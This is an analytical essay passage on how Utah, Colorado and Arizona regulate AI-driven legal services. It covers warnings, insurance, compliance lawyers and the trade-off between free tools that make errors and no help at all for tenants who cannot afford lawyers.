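The sandbox is due to end in autumn 2027. For software, the working group's draft would replace it with an exemption from the rules on practising law without a licence. A company could offer legal help through AI as long as it gave users three conspicuous warnings: the tool is not a lawyer, conversations with it are not confidential and could be used in court, and it makes mistakes and is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The draft left open whether some involvement by a lawyer would also be required.

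The warning about confidentiality is useful because many people would not expect an opponent to read their chats. The warning about mistakes is unlikely to help much. Even the solicitor in *Cork v Smith* did not act on several similar warnings, and a tenant who reads that the software may be wrong still can't tell which sentences are wrong.

The draft leaves users free to sue but acknowledges that people who represent themselves may be unable to afford it. In January, the same group had warned the Utah Supreme Court in a preliminary report that experience with the sandbox did not support relying on consumer complaints alone. Its new proposal includes no vetting or audits, so it also depends on users to notice the harm and act on it.

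Amir and colleagues had raised a related problem with sandboxes. In some American courts, breaking a rule meant to protect the public can itself count as proof of negligence. A company that the regulator has exempted from the rule doesn't break it, so its customers have to prove negligence another way. Utah could fix much of this by making insurance a fourth condition of the exemption. A user could then claim on the insurance without suing, and the state would not have to hire anyone to vet the software, though it would have to set minimum terms for the policies.

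Colorado has been more cautious. According to the Utah draft, Colorado's lawyer regulator has promised not to prosecute certain providers for three years if they meet conditions that include supervision by a lawyer or another form of quality assurance. The promise does not cover cases about imprisonment, juvenile detention, safety or custody.

### Arizona's compliance lawyers

Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership of law firms but kept its rules on who may practise law. An AI company there can own a law firm, but its software can't act as the lawyer. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the state had approved more than 150 applications for firms with outside owners, which Arizona calls alternative business structures.

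One of them, Eudia Counsel, belongs to Eudia, an AI start-up that had announced up to $105 million in funding when it won approval for the firm in June 2025, as Law360's *Legal AI Startup Eudia Launches Law Firm In Arizona* reports. The firm offers "AI-augmented" help with mergers and contracts.

Several people in such a firm have to deal with the regulator. Under the original rules of the Arizona Supreme Court (2020), each firm needs a compliance lawyer, an active member of the state bar responsible for making sure the firm follows the rules. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that advises applicants, lists approval forms for that lawyer, a designated principal, and anyone who owns at least 10% of the business or has authority to make its decisions. The lawyers who do the work still hold their own licences, which they can lose. Utah's sandbox never required a compliance lawyer.

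The Arizona Supreme Court can refuse a firm a licence because of its choice of compliance lawyer. In May 2026, the court's committee recommended licensing a firm called Forward Slash Law, though some members voted against it. The court refused the licence in June. In *Administrative Order No. 2026-86* (2026), the chief justice explained that the proposed compliance lawyer had too little experience to do the job for more than one firm. The firm may apply again with a different compliance lawyer.

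The court has been less demanding about what the compliance lawyer checks. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-99* (2026), which licensed another firm, Casium Legal, in July, sets out the committee's condition that the compliance lawyer audit the firm's policies and procedures twice a year, write a report and keep it. The order doesn't mention AI. An audit of policies and procedures would have found very little wrong at Sullivan & Cromwell. For an AI-based firm, the court could require the lawyer to test a random sample of finished work and send it the results.

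Arizona's approach gives clients someone to contact. The State Bar of Arizona's *A Best Practices Guide for the Compliance Lawyer* recommends that the firm's fee agreement include the compliance lawyer's name and contact details. A client with a bad contract could call that lawyer and ask what happened. Whether the client got a good answer would depend on what records the firm kept and whether its owner let the lawyer see how the software worked. A lawyer who could not inspect or stop the software would likely become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little power to prevent.

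### People who would otherwise have no help

Amir and colleagues' best argument is that if the law requires a lawyer to review everything, many people who can't afford a lawyer will get no help.

In May 2026, Sateesh Nori, who works on access to justice in New York, told Utah's working group about two tools his organisation built. Roxanne AI helps tenants with poor housing conditions, and Depositron helps them recover their security deposits. Both might have to shut down if New York passes its bill restricting professional advice from chatbots.

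Suppose 1,000 tenants are each owed a £1,000 deposit and only 100 would get it back unaided. With a free tool, 500 claim their deposits. The tool's mistakes ruin 50 of those claims, and the other 450 tenants get their money. If a lawyer had to review each claim for £200, perhaps only 150 tenants would go ahead. Even if all of them succeeded, 300 fewer tenants would be paid. Most of the 50 tenants whose claims the tool ruined would have recovered nothing without it.

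The argument is much weaker when a mistake can leave someone worse off than doing nothing. A tenant who botches a deposit claim has usually lost a deposit she wasn't going to get back, but one who follows bad advice about an eviction can lose a home she might have kept by turning up at court. Graciela Dela Torre already had a lawyer, who was right, and by Nippon Life's account she dismissed him after ChatGPT's answers supported her position. Colorado's exceptions for imprisonment, safety and custody roughly follow this distinction, and evictions and deportations should be exceptions too.

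Outside ownership has also not clearly done much for people who can't afford lawyers. An early study, described in LawSites' *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022), found that the only providers in Utah or Arizona serving mainly poor people were non-profits in Utah's sandbox. Arizona's firms mostly served small businesses and middle-income people. A February 2026 interim report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) noted that no firm with outside owners had yet shown a measurable effect on access to justice. Eudia Counsel's clients are companies doing deals. Amir and colleagues would reply, correctly, that Utah never got to test the cheap, lawyer-free services they have in mind.

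The users of those services would be the least able to notice an error. A tenant who loses after bad advice may well conclude that the law was against her. She won't complain to a regulator or claim on the insurance, and the company's premium will stay low. If only one client in ten notices, as in the second row of the table, the insurer receives claims for only £10,000 of the £100,000 in losses and charges the company as if its software were ten times safer than it is.

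So the insurer or the regulator has to look for errors itself. If it had lawyers check 300 of the 10,000 matters at random, it would expect to find only one or two of the 50 unrelated errors, and the clients affected by the rest would never hear about them. But the flaw that affects 20% of matters would turn up in about 60 of the 300. The company could then search its records for the rest of the 2,000 affected clients and tell them while some still had time to act.
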